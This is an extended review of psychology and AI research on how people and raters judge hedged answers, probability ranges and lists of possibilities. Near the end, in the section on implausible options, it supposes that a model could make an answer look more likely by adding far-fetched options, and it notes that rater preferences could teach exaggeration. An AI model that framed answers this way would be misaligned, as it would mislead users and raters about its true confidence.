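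Noise could produce the same averages. In a model by Costello and Watts, people misread each remembered case with probability d, so they count some hits as misses and some misses as hits. The average estimate is then (1 − 2d)p + d. If people misread one case in five, the estimate is again 0.6p + 0.2.

To separate the two models, Zhu and colleagues used conditional questions, such as how likely it is to be frosty on a day that is icy. The noise model allows for misreading both the ice and the frost, while the Bayesian sampler treats the question like any other. They asked 59 students about the weather in England and fitted the models to each person's average answers. The Bayesian sampler was the best fit for 40 students, the noise model for 18, and uncorrected proportions for one. In another experiment, the Bayesian sampler was the best fit for 52 of 84 students. But when they fitted the full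 spread of answers from that experiment, the noise model did better for most students once the models could use 24 or more samples. Rounding may partly explain this, since people like to answer in multiples of five or ten. Castillo, Li and Sanborn (2026), in *The samplr package*, note that the models also predict different relationships between a person's average estimate and how much the estimates vary, which gives another way to tell them apart.

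Economists have a related theory called noisy coding. Mel Win Khaw, Ziang Li and Michael Woodford propose that the brain registers quantities imprecisely, and that people compensate by leaning toward the values they expect. They used a model with noise in the perception of sums of money to explain why people turn down small gambles with favorable odds. Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber looked more broadly at cognitive uncertainty, their term for a person's doubt about whether their own answer is the best one. They asked people to report this doubt and found that those who reported more of it gave answers closer to the middle, both when valuing gambles and when judging probabilities. On this view, much of the weighting curve could come from people being unsure what a gamble is worth.

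Noisy coding predicts the same kind of compression in raters, who would perceive 55%, 70% and 95% as closer together and closer to the middle than they are. It doesn't specify the amount of compression, which should be larger for raters who find the question hard. The middle can also vary with the question, so with four possible illnesses, a confused rater might lean toward 25% instead of 50%.

### Telling the models apart

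The table adds a stated 5% and a stated certainty to the three original figures.

| | 5% | 55% | 70% | 95% | Certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold at one half | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Weighting curve, γ = 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.79 | 1 |
| Simplest gist | possible | possible | possible | possible | certain |
| Majority of three samples | 0.01 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Pull toward the middle, 0.6p + 0.2 | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.80 |

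The rows measure different things. The weighting curve gives the value of a bet, the samples give the share of raters who back A, and the last row gives an average estimate. So it makes sense to compare the steps within a row, but not the figures in a column.

The step from 95% to certainty best distinguishes these models. It is worth 0.21 on the weighting curve, and in gist it is the only step that matters. With three samples or a pull toward the middle, it is worth 0.03 or less. So if raters strongly prefer "certainly A" to "95% A", that points to the curve or to gist. Comparing "certainly A" with "55% A" as well could separate those two, because the curve predicts a much stronger preference for certainty over 55% than over 95%, while gist predicts the same preference in both cases. Replacing the numbers with words would also help, since the preference should remain if gist explains it.

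If raters judge by sampling, the same rater should give different verdicts on the same answer from one day to the next, most often when the stated probability is near 50%. Such inconsistency isn't conclusive, because it has many possible causes. In Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, the cash values that students gave the same gambles in different sessions had a correlation of only 0.55. Paying raters for accuracy is a better test. Zhu and colleagues point out that people pick the likelier option more consistently when the rewards are higher, as they would if they drew more samples. But Tversky and Kahneman found that payment made little difference to choices between gambles. To test for noisy coding, researchers could ask raters how sure they are of each rating and see whether the less certain ratings are closer to the middle.

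Some existing evidence favors a threshold over the other models. In Johnson and Hill's stock-index experiment, the policy with a 30% chance had no effect on the average prediction. The weighting curve gives 30% a weight of at least 0.32. Among people who draw three samples, 22% would base their prediction on the less likely policy, which would move the average. A pull toward the middle turns 30% into 38%, and people who rely on gist would still treat the policy as possible. Unlike these models, a threshold explains why people would ignore the policy altogether, as long as participants weren't just naming the most likely value.

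The threshold and the simplest gist are coarse because both put 70% and 75% in the same category. The weighting curve and the pull toward the middle shrink the gap between 70% and 75% to about 0.03, but a large enough set of ratings would still show it. Sampling is coarse only for individual raters. No single verdict distinguishes 70% from 75%, but the share of raters who back A rises from 78% to 84%.

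## Do people punish an adviser for giving a range or a probability?

Like raters, people who ask for advice have to judge someone else's answer to a question they can't settle themselves. Psychologists have studied these judgments for decades, and their results seem to conflict. In some experiments people prefer advisers who sound certain, and in others they prefer those who give a range or a probability. Much depends on how the adviser words the uncertainty and on whether people already know the right answer when they judge.

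### Narrow and wrong, or wide and right

For *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, Yaniv and Foster (1997) told people that the United Nations had 159 member countries in 1987. They asked which of two estimates of that number was better, "140 to 150" or "50 to 300". Only the second contains the right number, but 90% of people preferred the first.

Yaniv and Foster explain this as a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness. They measure inaccuracy by the normalized error, (t − m)/g, where t is the true answer, m is the midpoint of the range and g is its width. With a true answer of 159, the error is (159 − 145)/10 = 1.4 for "140 to 150" and (159 − 175)/250, or about −0.06, for "50 to 300". The minus sign only shows that the midpoint was too high. Dividing by the width makes the same miss count for more when the range is narrower. In an earlier paper, *Judgement, Graininess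 and Categories* (1990), Yaniv and Foster give the example of two men who both reach a meeting at 5:15. The one who promised to come at "5:00" seems later than the one who promised "fivish".

By normalized error alone, the wide estimate wins easily. But people also dislike width, because a wide range tells them little. Yaniv and Foster (1995), in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, report three studies in which people ranked estimates, and the rankings fitted a model that simply adds the two considerations together. To see what such a model implies, suppose that people score an estimate by

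|t − m|/g + α ln g

where a lower score is better and α sets how much they dislike width. The narrow estimate then scores 1.4 + 2.30α and the wide one 0.06 + 5.52α, so people prefer the narrow one if α is above about 0.41.

The same formula shows how wide a range an adviser should give to please these people. If the adviser's best guess is off by E on average, the expected score is E/g + α ln g, which is lowest when g = E/α. With α = 0.41, the best width is about 2.4 times the average error. If the errors follow a bell curve, a range that wide contains the truth about two thirds of the time, and a larger α makes the best range narrower. The range would have to be twice as wide to contain the truth 95% of the time. An AI model that learned from such people would therefore give ranges that miss at least a third of the time.

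People's own ranges are even narrower. When Yaniv and Foster asked 43 people for ranges that they were 95% sure contained the answer, the ranges contained it 43% of the time. The median respondent would have had to make them 17 times wider to reach 95%. Yaniv and Foster think people use the width of a range to signal roughly how far off they expect to be, rather than to set limits that almost always contain the answer. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) found that people who know little about a question often give a more precise answer than their own confidence justifies, because a broader one would be uninformative. They can avoid choosing between the two by saying "I don't know" where the rules allow it.

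Timing makes the problem worse. Yaniv and Foster point out that listeners can reward an estimate for being informative as soon as they hear it, but can reward it for being accurate only after they learn the truth. A rater who never learns the truth can therefore reward only informativeness.

### The edge of a range

In Yaniv and Foster's model, a normalized error of 0.51 is hardly worse than one of 0.49, even though a range contains the truth only when the error is between −0.5 and 0.5. But Teigen, Løhre and Hohle (2018), in *The boundary effect*, found that people treat the edge of a range as a dividing line between right and wrong.

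In one of their experiments, 248 Americans read two forecasts of how far a river would flood. Geologist A gave a 50% probability that the water would extend 4 to 7 km, and Geologist B gave a 90% probability that it would extend 2 to 9 km. The forecasts are compatible, and both could come from the same calculation. Participants then learned how far the water had gone and rated each forecast from 1 (completely wrong) to 7 (completely correct):

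| Actual distance | A: 4 to 7 km (50%) | B: 2 to 9 km (90%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 km | 2.58 | 6.06 |
| 3 km | 3.46 | 6.03 |
| 8 km | 3.85 | 5.92 |
| 9 km | 2.79 | 6.21 |

People rated B about the same wherever the water stopped within B's range, even at the edge. They rated A low throughout, and lower the further the water was from A's range. People therefore care how far a range misses the outcome, but not where in the range the outcome falls when it doesn't miss.

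These ratings are harsh on A, since a well-calibrated 50% range misses half the time. The participants had noticed the percentages, because 87% of them said that B conveyed more certainty, but they ignored them when judging who was correct. The participants in the snail experiments similarly ignored probabilities they had stated themselves. Being good with numbers didn't help either, since in another experiment the more numerate students drew an even sharper distinction between a wide range that contained the outcome and a narrow one that missed it.

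Different wording can lead people to judge a forecast less harshly. When a hydrologist predicted that a lake would rise by 20 to 60 cm and it rose by 70 cm, students rated the forecast 4.20. In a similar experiment, a forecast that the lake "can" rise by 60 cm got 5.72 for the same outcome.

The boundary effect seems to contradict the United Nations result, where people preferred the range that missed. Teigen and colleagues point out that their participants judged how correct a forecast was, while Yaniv and Foster's participants chose the better estimate. The narrow United Nations estimate also missed by only 9 countries, and the wide one was misleading. In a similar experiment by McKenzie and Amin, one student predicts that the next person to enter a room will be over 6 feet 8 inches tall, and another predicts someone shorter. The person is 6 feet 7. Most people prefer the first prediction,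 which is wrong but bold. So raters who choose the better of two answers may forgive a near miss that raters who check facts would mark as an error.

### A taste for confidence

The best-known evidence that people favor confident advisers comes from comparisons between probabilities. In 1997 Gideon Keren described two weather forecasters, one who gave a 90% chance of rain on each of four days and one who gave 75%. It rained on three of the days, so the second forecaster was perfectly calibrated, but many people judged the first to be better. The second also had a slightly better Brier score, with an average loss of 0.19 against 0.21. But the first was closer to the truth on three of the four days, and so would win a day-by-day comparison for the same reason that a plain "A" wins most comparisons in the 70/30 case.

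In 2004 Paul Price and Eric Stone had people compare financial advisers who estimated the chance that various stocks would rise. People tended to prefer an adviser who gave extreme probabilities, even an overconfident one, to a well-calibrated adviser who gave moderate ones. Price and Stone called this the confidence heuristic. Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice*, describe it as a presumption that people who show more confidence know more. They add that people prefer overconfident advisers at least when they can't easily find out who was right, as is usually the case for a rater without an answer key.

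However, these experiments compare a high probability with a lower one. They suggest that raters may prefer "90% A" to "70% A", and that training on their ratings could teach a model to exaggerate, but they don't show that people would rather have no probability at all.

### Unsure advisers and uncertain advice

*Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) separated the adviser's confidence from the certainty of the advice. In 11 studies, 4,806 participants received advice and then forecast an uncertain event. In most of the studies, they predicted the results of basketball or baseball games later that day and earned more if they were right. The experimenters based the advice on betting odds, so it was always good, and presented each piece as coming from a different person. Participants rated how persuasive the advice was and how knowledgeable, competent, credible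 and trustworthy the adviser seemed, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020).

A blog post by a population forecaster, *Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice* (2022), quotes the results for each wording:

| Wording | Rating compared with a plain "the Cubs will win" or a single number |
|---|---|
| "I am not sure, but ..." | Lower |
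| "The Cubs will probably win" | Lower |
| A range of points | No lower |
| "I am 57% confident that ..." | About the same |
| "There is a 57% chance that ..." | Higher |
| "There is about a 57% chance that ..." | Higher |

Gaertig and Simmons also let people choose between two advisers, one who made a plain prediction and one who gave an approximate chance. About five in six people chose the one who gave the chance, whether that was the first or the second adviser. The share who chose the second adviser was 82.4% when that adviser gave the chance and 16.2% when that adviser made the plain prediction.

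This is strong evidence against a general dislike of probabilities, but the setting favored probabilities. People know that a game can go either way, so an adviser who says a team "will" win may seem naive. INSEAD Knowledge's *Can Advisors Afford to Give Uncertain Advice?* reports that people also rated probabilities such as 73% or 85% more favorably than ones near 50%, apparently because they found them more informative. According to the same article, Gaertig and Simmons warn that a manager who has already settled on a job candidate may prefer to hear that this person is "definitely" the best. A rater who already believes A may likewise prefer an answer that states A with certainty.

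The table also shows that people respond to how doubt is worded, not only to how much of it there is. "Probably" did worse than a plain prediction, while "a 57% chance", barely better than a coin toss, did better. Some wordings may do worse because they sound like a confession of ignorance. Ülkümen and colleagues argue in *Two Dimensions of Subjective Uncertainty* that "I am 90% sure" mainly conveys a gap in the speaker's knowledge, while "there is a 90% chance" mainly conveys randomness in the world. That fits the low ratings for "I am not sure" and the difference between "57% confident" and "a 57% chance". It doesn't obviously explain "probably", which doesn't mention the speaker. In a conference talk, Rude (2023) asked whether the kind of uncertainty people perceive could reconcile the work on overconfidence with the work on uncertain advice.

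People may blame an adviser more for doubt about a settled fact than for doubt about a game. If they do, the results for sports may not apply to many of the questions that people ask AI models. For example, an undated letter was written in a particular year, and an adviser who gives a range of dates is admitting to not knowing which. There is some evidence that people don't blame scientists for admitting doubt. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* describes an experiment in which college students read news articles about cancer research. They considered the scientist behind a study more trustworthy, and no less expert, when the scientist acknowledged the study's limitations.

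Gaertig and Simmons's 2023 paper comes closer to testing this, and it measures what people do with advice instead of how they rate it. In 12 studies, 17,615 people made predictions and then saw an adviser's best guess, with or without a range around it. For a football game, the adviser might guess a total of 45 points and add that there was a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60. In most of the studies, people then chose whether their own guess or the adviser's would determine their bonus. In the sports studies, the range made them about 3 percentage points more likely to choose the adviser's. The difference went in this direction in 11 of the 12 studies and was statistically significant in seven.

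In the last study, participants estimated how many of 100 people in an earlier survey had, for example, preferred politics to sports, so the uncertainty was purely a lack of knowledge. They chose the adviser's guess 35% of the time when it came alone and 41% of the time when it came with a range, whether that was a 75% range or a wider 95% range. Gaertig and Simmons suggest that people care more about seeing that an adviser has considered uncertainty than about how much uncertainty there is, as long as the range isn't absurdly narrow or wide. If so, a model could earn credit for giving a range without getting its width right. In one of the baseball studies, the experimenters drew the adviser's guesses at random, and adding a range still raised the share of people who followed them from 31% to 35%.

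People did use the ranges to check their own guesses. In the survey study, seeing the 95% range raised how often participants chose the adviser's guess from 36% to 46% when their own guess fell outside the range. When their guess fell inside, the rate dropped from 32% to 28%, although that drop could be chance. A study of predicted COVID-19 deaths found the same pattern, and its drop was statistically significant. People whose guess is inside the range may feel that it is already right, as we would expect from the boundary effect.

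### Why "likely" and "likely" make "very likely"

People also combine verbal forecasts differently from numeric ones. Mislavsky and Gaertig (2019), in *Combining probability forecasts*, found that when two advisers each give an event a 60% chance, people tend to average the numbers and conclude that the chance is 60%, but when both say it is "likely", people tend to count the second forecast as an additional reason and conclude that it is very likely. This difference appeared for probabilities above and below 50%, and whether the forecasts arrived together or one after the other. It also affected which products people chose and when they bought them.

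Neither averaging forecasts nor going further than the average is always right. Suppose an event starts with a 50% chance and each of two advisers has evidence that raises it to 60%, or odds of 1.5 to 1. If they have separate evidence, the odds multiply to 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1, or a 69% chance. If they rely on the same evidence, the chance stays at 60%. People who understood this would average when advisers share their evidence and go further when they don't, whatever the format. Strueder and Windschitl note in *Combining Forecasts From Advisors* that past research, mostly with numbers, has found people often insensitive to whether the advice is independent.

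The format of the forecasts may suggest how to combine them, since it is easy to average 60 and 60 but there is no obvious way to average two words. Mislavsky and Gaertig tested two other explanations, that people think verbal forecasts contain more independent information and that people find numbers harder to evaluate, but their experiments didn't consistently support either one.

The difference could affect ratings because a rater usually reads two answers to the same question. If both say that A is "likely", the rater may conclude that A is more probable than either answer implied, and then find both answers too cautious. Two answers that say "60%" shouldn't have this effect. When the answers come from the same model, the rater's extra confidence would be mostly unjustified, because the answers are far from independent.

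### Once people know the answer

Gaertig and Simmons's participants judged advice before the event, and nobody told them afterwards whether their predictions had been right. People who know the outcome judge differently. In another of Teigen and colleagues' experiments, one geologist predicted that lava would flow 25 to 35 km and another predicted 5 to 55 km. Beforehand, 87% of participants thought that the geologist with the narrow range used more advanced models. Those who then learned that the lava had flowed 55 km gave that geologist's forecast an average rating of 2.37 out of 7, and the wide one 5.47. (Before the flood, where the geologists also stated their confidence, a majority favored the one with the wide range.)

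In *Superforecasting* (2015), Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner describe people who judge a probability forecast only by whether it was on the "wrong side of maybe", meaning the wrong side of 50%. In 2012, prediction markets gave about a 75% chance that the US Supreme Court would strike down President Obama's health care law. The court upheld it, and a New York Times journalist concluded that the market had been wrong, although a well-calibrated market's 75% forecasts should fail one time in four.

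People also judge decisions partly by their outcomes, a tendency called outcome bias. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey showed in 1988 that people rate a doctor's decision to perform a risky heart operation more highly if they read that the patient survived, even though the doctor knew the same facts either way. A rater with an answer key is prone to this bias because the key shows what turned out to be true, not what the evidence supported.

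But raters who have an answer key sometimes prefer a range to a single number. Teigen and colleagues asked students how much expertise they saw in two hydrologists and how much they would trust them in future. One had predicted that a lake would rise by 40 cm, and the other by 20 to 60 cm. When the lake rose by exactly 40 cm, the first scored 6.18 and the second 5.18. At 50 cm they scored about the same, and at 60 cm the second scored higher, 5.10 to 4.47. Raters like these would reward a model for giving single numbers on questions it can answer exactly and ranges on questions where its estimates are usually inaccurate, which is roughly how one would want an honest adviser to answer.

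A stated probability protects an adviser less than a range does. People count a range or a list of possibilities as a hit if it contains the right answer. But "70% A" is never completely right, because the adviser could have said 100% if A is true, and favored the wrong answer if A is false. Teigen and colleagues suspect that when a forecaster gives an event a 60% chance and it happens, people feel the forecaster was on the right track but a bit too low. They add that some listeners might give more credit for "at least a 50% chance", which is less precise but allows for a higher probability.

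## How do people judge an answer that lists several possibilities?

In the 70/30 case, a model can answer "A or B" or include the probabilities, as in "70% A, 30% B". Listing possibilities changes how likely each one seems to people, even without stated probabilities.

### Naming the alternatives

To judge how likely A is, people have to weigh it against everything else that might be true. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler modeled this comparison in *Support Theory* (1994). They call the perceived strength of the evidence for a possibility its support, s, and the judged probability of A is

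P(A) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(not A))

The theory's main claim is that "something else" often gets less support than its parts would get separately. Suppose that illness A has a support of 7 and "some other illness" has a support of 3, so people give A a 70% chance. If a doctor names three other illnesses and each gets a support of 2, the alternatives add up to 6, and people give A a chance of only 7/13, or 54%, although the evidence hasn't changed. Naming the parts is called unpacking. Unpacking the possibility that people are judging makes it seem more likely, so they give "flu, pneumonia or another infection" a higher chance than "an infection".

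Tversky and Koehler found that when there are only two possibilities, people's probabilities for them add up to 100%. Raters who know that the answer must be A or B should therefore think A equally likely whether or not the reply mentions B. Raters who had only a vague "something else" in mind should become less sure of A when they read "A or B". That may raise their rating of the list, because they now have a reason to want B mentioned.

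Giving a probability for each possibility can reverse the effect of unpacking. People sometimes judge an outcome less likely when they learn the probability of every path that leads to it, as if "10% flu, 10% pneumonia, 10% another infection" came to less than 30%. In *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024) reanalyzed the original experiments and found that a small group of people with extremely low estimates accounted for much of this effect. They suspected that people were misinterpreting the numbers.

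### How the rest of the probability is divided

A possibility can also seem more or less likely depending on how its rivals share the remaining probability. Windschitl and Wells (1998), in *The Alternative-Outcomes Effect*, told people that a student called Randy cleans 30 of a university's 50 classrooms. In one version, Sylvia cleans the other 20. In another, four students clean 7, 5, 5 and 3. The chance that Randy cleaned a particular room is 60% in both, but people thought it more likely when he had four weak rivals instead of one strong one. Two other scenarios had the same result, but only when people answered on a scale of words such as "impossible" and "certain":

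| Average rating of the same chance | Words: weaker rivals | Words: one strong rival | Percentages: weaker rivals | Percentages: one strong rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 of 88 raffle tickets (0 to 10) | 6.1 | 5.3 | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| 2 of 9 cookies (0 to 10) | 4.2 | 3.1 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| 30 of 50 classrooms (21-point scale) | 13.9 | 11.9 | 12.3 | 11.7 |

In the classroom study, the difference on the verbal scale was nearly one standard deviation. Windschitl and Wells think people intuitively compare a possibility with its strongest rival instead of with all its rivals together, and that being asked for a percentage prompts them to calculate. The evidence for that contrast is weaker than it looks in the table, because the two scales differed significantly only in the cookie study.

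The effect persists even when people see the numbers. Windschitl and Wells showed people a weather map that gave their town a 27% chance of being hit by a hurricane. People rated their concern at 7.0 out of 9 when the map divided the remaining chance among six stretches of coast, none above 17%, and at 6.1 when it gave one other stretch 70%. They were equally inclined to flee in both cases. In another study, 80 people chose between two raffles, each with 25 slots. Their chances of winning were the same in both, but 65% avoided the raffle in which one person held seven slots.

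Raters usually pick the better answer without stating a probability, so their task is more like the ones that show the effect. If the effect carries over to rating, "70% A, 30% B" will leave raters less sure of A than "70% A, 10% B, 10% C, 10% D". A rater who believes A may then prefer the second list, even if the first is the honest one. If the answer is just "A or B", their confidence in A will depend on how strong a rival B seems.

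### Options that nobody believes

Adding implausible options to a list can make the leading one seem more likely. Windschitl and Chambers (2004), in *The Dud-Alternative Effect in Likelihood Judgment*, asked 44 students questions such as how likely it was that pizza had come first in a survey of children's favorite dinners. Some students were told the options were pizza and hamburger, while others were given a list that also included eggplant parmesan and grilled fish. The paper calls these additions duds because hardly anyone thinks they could win. Over ten such questions, the duds raised the average rating from 8.55 to 9.37 on an 11-point scale, or by about one standard deviation. In a follow-up, the duds raised hypothetical bets from $3.36 to $3.77, out of a maximum of $5, but left percentage estimates almost unchanged, at 67% and 69%.

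Support theory doesn't predict that adding weak options will make A seem more likely, because an extra alternative should add to the support for "not A". Windschitl and Chambers favor contrast as the explanation. An option such as pizza looks better next to a weak one such as grilled fish. The effect depends on the added options being very weak. In raffles, adding players with only a few tickets raised people's optimism about winning from 6.09 to 6.46 on a 9-point scale, but adding players with a middling number did not.

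Time pressure and the type of scale also affect these judgments. Windschitl and Chambers told 193 students to judge raffles as accurately as they could. Those who had three seconds and a scale without numbers rated their chances 4 points higher out of 100 when there were duds. Those who gave percentages at their own pace correctly rated them lower, by 3.8 points. Windschitl and Krizan (2005), in *Contingent Approaches to Making Likelihood Judgments about Polychotomous Cases*, likewise found that people relied more on comparisons between possibilities under time pressure and on scales without numbers. Raters who hurriedly click on the better answer work under similar conditions.

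A model could therefore make A look more likely by adding two far-fetched options, turning "A or B" into "A or B, or conceivably C or D". The longer list looks more cautious but may leave the rater more confident in A. Attaching numbers might not prevent this, because the students misjudged the chances even though they could see exactly how many tickets each player held.

### When "A or B" is a worse answer than "A"

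"A or B" can't be less likely to be true than "A", but it can still be a worse answer. In *Good Guesses* (Dorst and Mandelkern, 2021), two philosophers imagine a student called Latif who must choose between four law schools. Judging by past applicants, there is a 38% chance that he will go to Yale, 30% Harvard, 20% Stanford and 12% NYU. "Yale" is a natural guess, and so is "Yale or Harvard". "Yale or Stanford" is odd because it skips a likelier school. "Not Yale" is odd too, despite being 62% likely. Dorst and Mandelkern explain these intuitions with a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness, as Yaniv and Foster did for ranges. They score a guess by

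P × J^Q

where P is the probability that the guess is true, Q is the share of possible answers that it rules out, and J measures how much the guesser values being informative. If J is 1, only truth matters, and the best guess names all four schools. "Yale or Harvard" is best when J is between 2.80 and 10.25, and "Yale" is best above that.

In the 70/30 case, if A and B are the only possible answers, "A or B" rules out nothing and scores 1. "A" rules out half the answers and scores 0.7 × √J, which is higher than 1 if J is above about 2.04. If there are four possible answers, "A or B" rules out half of them, so "A" scores higher only if J is above about 4.16. A bare list is therefore a better reply to "What could it be?" than to "Is it A or B?", where it only repeats the question.

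In *Lossy encoding of distributions in judgment under uncertainty*, Quillien, Bramley and Lucas (2025) propose instead that a guess is a compressed summary of the speaker's probabilities. Someone who hears "red or green" infers that red and green are about equally likely, and that both are likelier than any color left out. A good guess leads the listener to nearly accurate probabilities. By this standard, "A or B" is misleading in the 70/30 case because it suggests 50% each. In the version of the model that best fitted one of their experiments, listeners take a named option to be twice as likely as an unnamed one, so "A" suggests 67%, close to the actual 70%.

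The Brier score shows how much the numbers matter. A reader who takes "A or B" to mean 50% each has an expected loss of 0.25, compared with 0.21 for "70% A, 30% B" and 0.211 for an "A" that the reader takes to mean 67%. The plain answer does worse than the bare list only if the reader takes it to mean more than 90%. So a rater who prefers "A" to "A or B" may be right, while the same preference over "70% A, 30% B" is harder to defend. (Quillien and colleagues ignore word order. If readers assume that the option named first is the likelier one, the bare list does better.)

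Quillien and colleagues also showed 77 people boxes of 12 balls in four colors and asked them to rate, from 1 (bad) to 9 (good), guesses about which color would come out. About half the participants rated guesses mainly by how likely they were to be right, and gave the highest ratings to guesses that named all four colors. Many of the others preferred a short guess when one color dominated. When nine balls were the same color, participants on average rated naming that color alone (right 75% of the time) higher than naming three colors (right 92% of the time).

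People were less cautious when they composed their own guesses. Almost all of the 64 other participants named a single color when nine of the 12 balls were that color, and most named two colors when six balls were one color and four were another. Quillien and colleagues suggest that people relied on probability in the rating task because they had no other explicit standard for a good guess.

Like the participants, raters judge answers instead of composing them, so perhaps half of them would prefer "A or B" to "A" because the longer answer is safer. That would be evidence against a general bias toward false certainty. But the participants could see the box and knew the probabilities, whereas a rater often doesn't know how likely B is. The guesses also didn't include numbers.

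### Raters and AI answers

No study has asked raters of AI answers to choose between "A", "A or B" and "70% A, 30% B". Two lines of research come close.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, report that raters in preference datasets systematically favor familiar text, which they call typicality bias. As *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) summarizes the finding, raters tend to prefer the response to which a base model (one trained only to continue text) assigns a higher probability, even when the two responses are equally correct.

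Typicality bias, raters' preference for familiar text, could raise or lower a list's rating, depending on the subject. Doctors often write "flu or possibly pneumonia", so that list should sound familiar, but few people would date a letter with "70% 1924, 30% 1931". If raters marked down the list with percentages, they might be reacting to its unusual form rather than to the probabilities. Researchers could check by comparing ratings of lists and single answers to which a base model assigns equal probability.

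Training on preferences can make a model give nearly the same response every time. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues get more variety by asking the model for a numbered list of responses with a probability for each. So a trained model can still produce such lists on request, although the probabilities it gives for several jokes, for example, don't measure how likely each joke is to be true.

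The other line of research is about ambiguous questions, such as one about "football" that could mean soccer or the American game. A model can assume one meaning, give an answer for each, or ask which one the user has in mind. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) speculate in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* that raters prefer a complete answer that assumes one meaning over a clarifying question, because they judge a single reply and don't see how the conversation would continue.

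They didn't test this on raters. They took models that always ask a clarifying question and trained them further on pairs of such questions, ranked in different ways. In one version, an existing reward model ranked the questions as single replies. In another, the better question was the one that led to the right answer more often after simulated users had replied to it. The researchers then tested the models on 1,960 questions, 1,172 of them ambiguous. These are the F1 scores, which combine how many of a model's answers are right with how many of the right answers it finds:

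| | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on ranked pairs | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Ranked by the reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Ranked by what happened next | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

Looking one step ahead scored 4 to 6 points higher than using the reward model. This shows that the reward model was poor at identifying useful clarifying questions, but not that it scored direct answers higher, since it ranked questions only against each other. It was trained on comparisons made by GPT-4, not by people.

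The same problem could affect an answer like "70% A, 30% B", because its value may become clear only when the user acts on it, for example by getting tested for B. Showing raters what the user does next might therefore also improve their ratings of lists. Zhang, Knox and Choi leave the study of replies that give an answer for each meaning to future research.

Researchers could test this directly by showing raters "70% A, 30% B" and "70% A, 10% B, 10% C, 10% D", on questions where they can't check the numbers, and asking how convincing A is in each. Raters who round 70% up to "true" should find A equally convincing in both, while those who compare A with its most likely alternative should find it more convincing in the second.

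## Do raters of AI answers mark down uncertainty?

Some comparisons that raters made for AI companies are public, so researchers can count how often raters chose the answer with a hedge. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues did this for four datasets in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) and concluded that raters are biased against uncertainty. This is still the most direct evidence about real ratings, but the difference they found is small, and a dislike of hedges is only one possible cause.

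### Three pairs in a thousand

Two of the datasets came from OpenAI, one of them made up of summaries. A third came from Anthropic, and the fourth is called Synthetic Instruct GPT Pairwise. Zhou and colleagues had already compiled 105 hedges and 76 strengtheners from the answers of language models, and they labeled the texts in the datasets in the same terms:

| | Chosen texts | Rejected texts |
|---|---|---|
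| Contain a hedge | 4.47% | 5.02% |
| Contain a strengthener | 2.72% | 2.95% |

Both differences are statistically significant. But in 1,000 pairs, about 45 of the chosen texts and 50 of the rejected ones contain a hedge, so reversing the choice in three pairs would remove that difference. Raters chose texts with a hedge 47% of the time and texts with a strengthener 48% of the time. They therefore didn't reward answers for sounding sure, and any bias they had favored plain statements.

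Zhou and colleagues also compared the kinds of wording directly, and the results aren't quite consistent. Raters chose plain texts 9% more often than texts with strengtheners, and hedged texts 8% less often than texts with strengtheners. If each kind of wording had a fixed reward, as in the Bradley–Terry model, these gaps would add up, and raters would choose hedged texts about 16% less often than plain ones, but they chose them 9% less often. Each comparison used different pairs of texts, so other differences between the texts may matter as much as the wording.

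Raters may have rejected hedged texts for reasons other than the uncertainty they express. The hedges that Zhou and colleagues found most often in models' answers include "I don't know" and "I cannot provide a definitive answer", and a rater may reject such an answer for being unhelpful. In a summary, "it is possible" may describe the doubts of someone in the original text. Harder questions can't explain the rejections, because both texts in a pair respond to the same prompt. The count also doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones.

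Zhou and colleagues treat all four datasets as records of human judgment, but they don't explain who or what labeled the fourth, synthetic one. Its name suggests that a model wrote at least some of the text. If a model also supplied the labels, those pairs aren't evidence about human raters. Readers can't exclude them, because the published percentages combine all four datasets.

Later work sometimes cites the paper for less direct evidence. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how models put uncertainty into words, infers a bias in the human data from the low scores a reward model gave to hedges. The counts are better evidence about raters, and they suggest a much weaker bias.

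### Relying on half an answer

Zhou and colleagues also tested how people interpret hedges. They showed 25 people questions about the capitals of little-known countries, each with only the beginning of an AI agent's reply, such as "I think it's...". Participants could rely on the agent or look up the answer later. They relied on the agent 86% of the time when the opening was plain, 89% when it contained a strengthener and 10% when it contained a hedge.

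These averages suggest that people read every answer as either certain or worthless. The results for individual phrases are much more gradual:

| Opening | Share who relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "Maybe it's" | 16% |
| "It is probable it's" | 24% |
| "I think it's" | 44% |
| "I believe it's" | 64% |
| "It's highly likely it's" | 77% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I'm 100% certain it's" | 96% |

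Zhou and colleagues put phrases of medium strength in a separate category, which the three averages don't include. Leaving them out makes the split between hedges and strengtheners look sharper than it is.

The game can't show whether any one person thinks in two levels, because it offered only two responses. In later rounds, players gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and got nothing for looking it up. If the answer is right with probability p, relying on it gains p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 points on average, so relying on it is the better choice whenever p is above 50%. Even someone who understands the difference between 70% and 95% should therefore rely on the answer in both cases.

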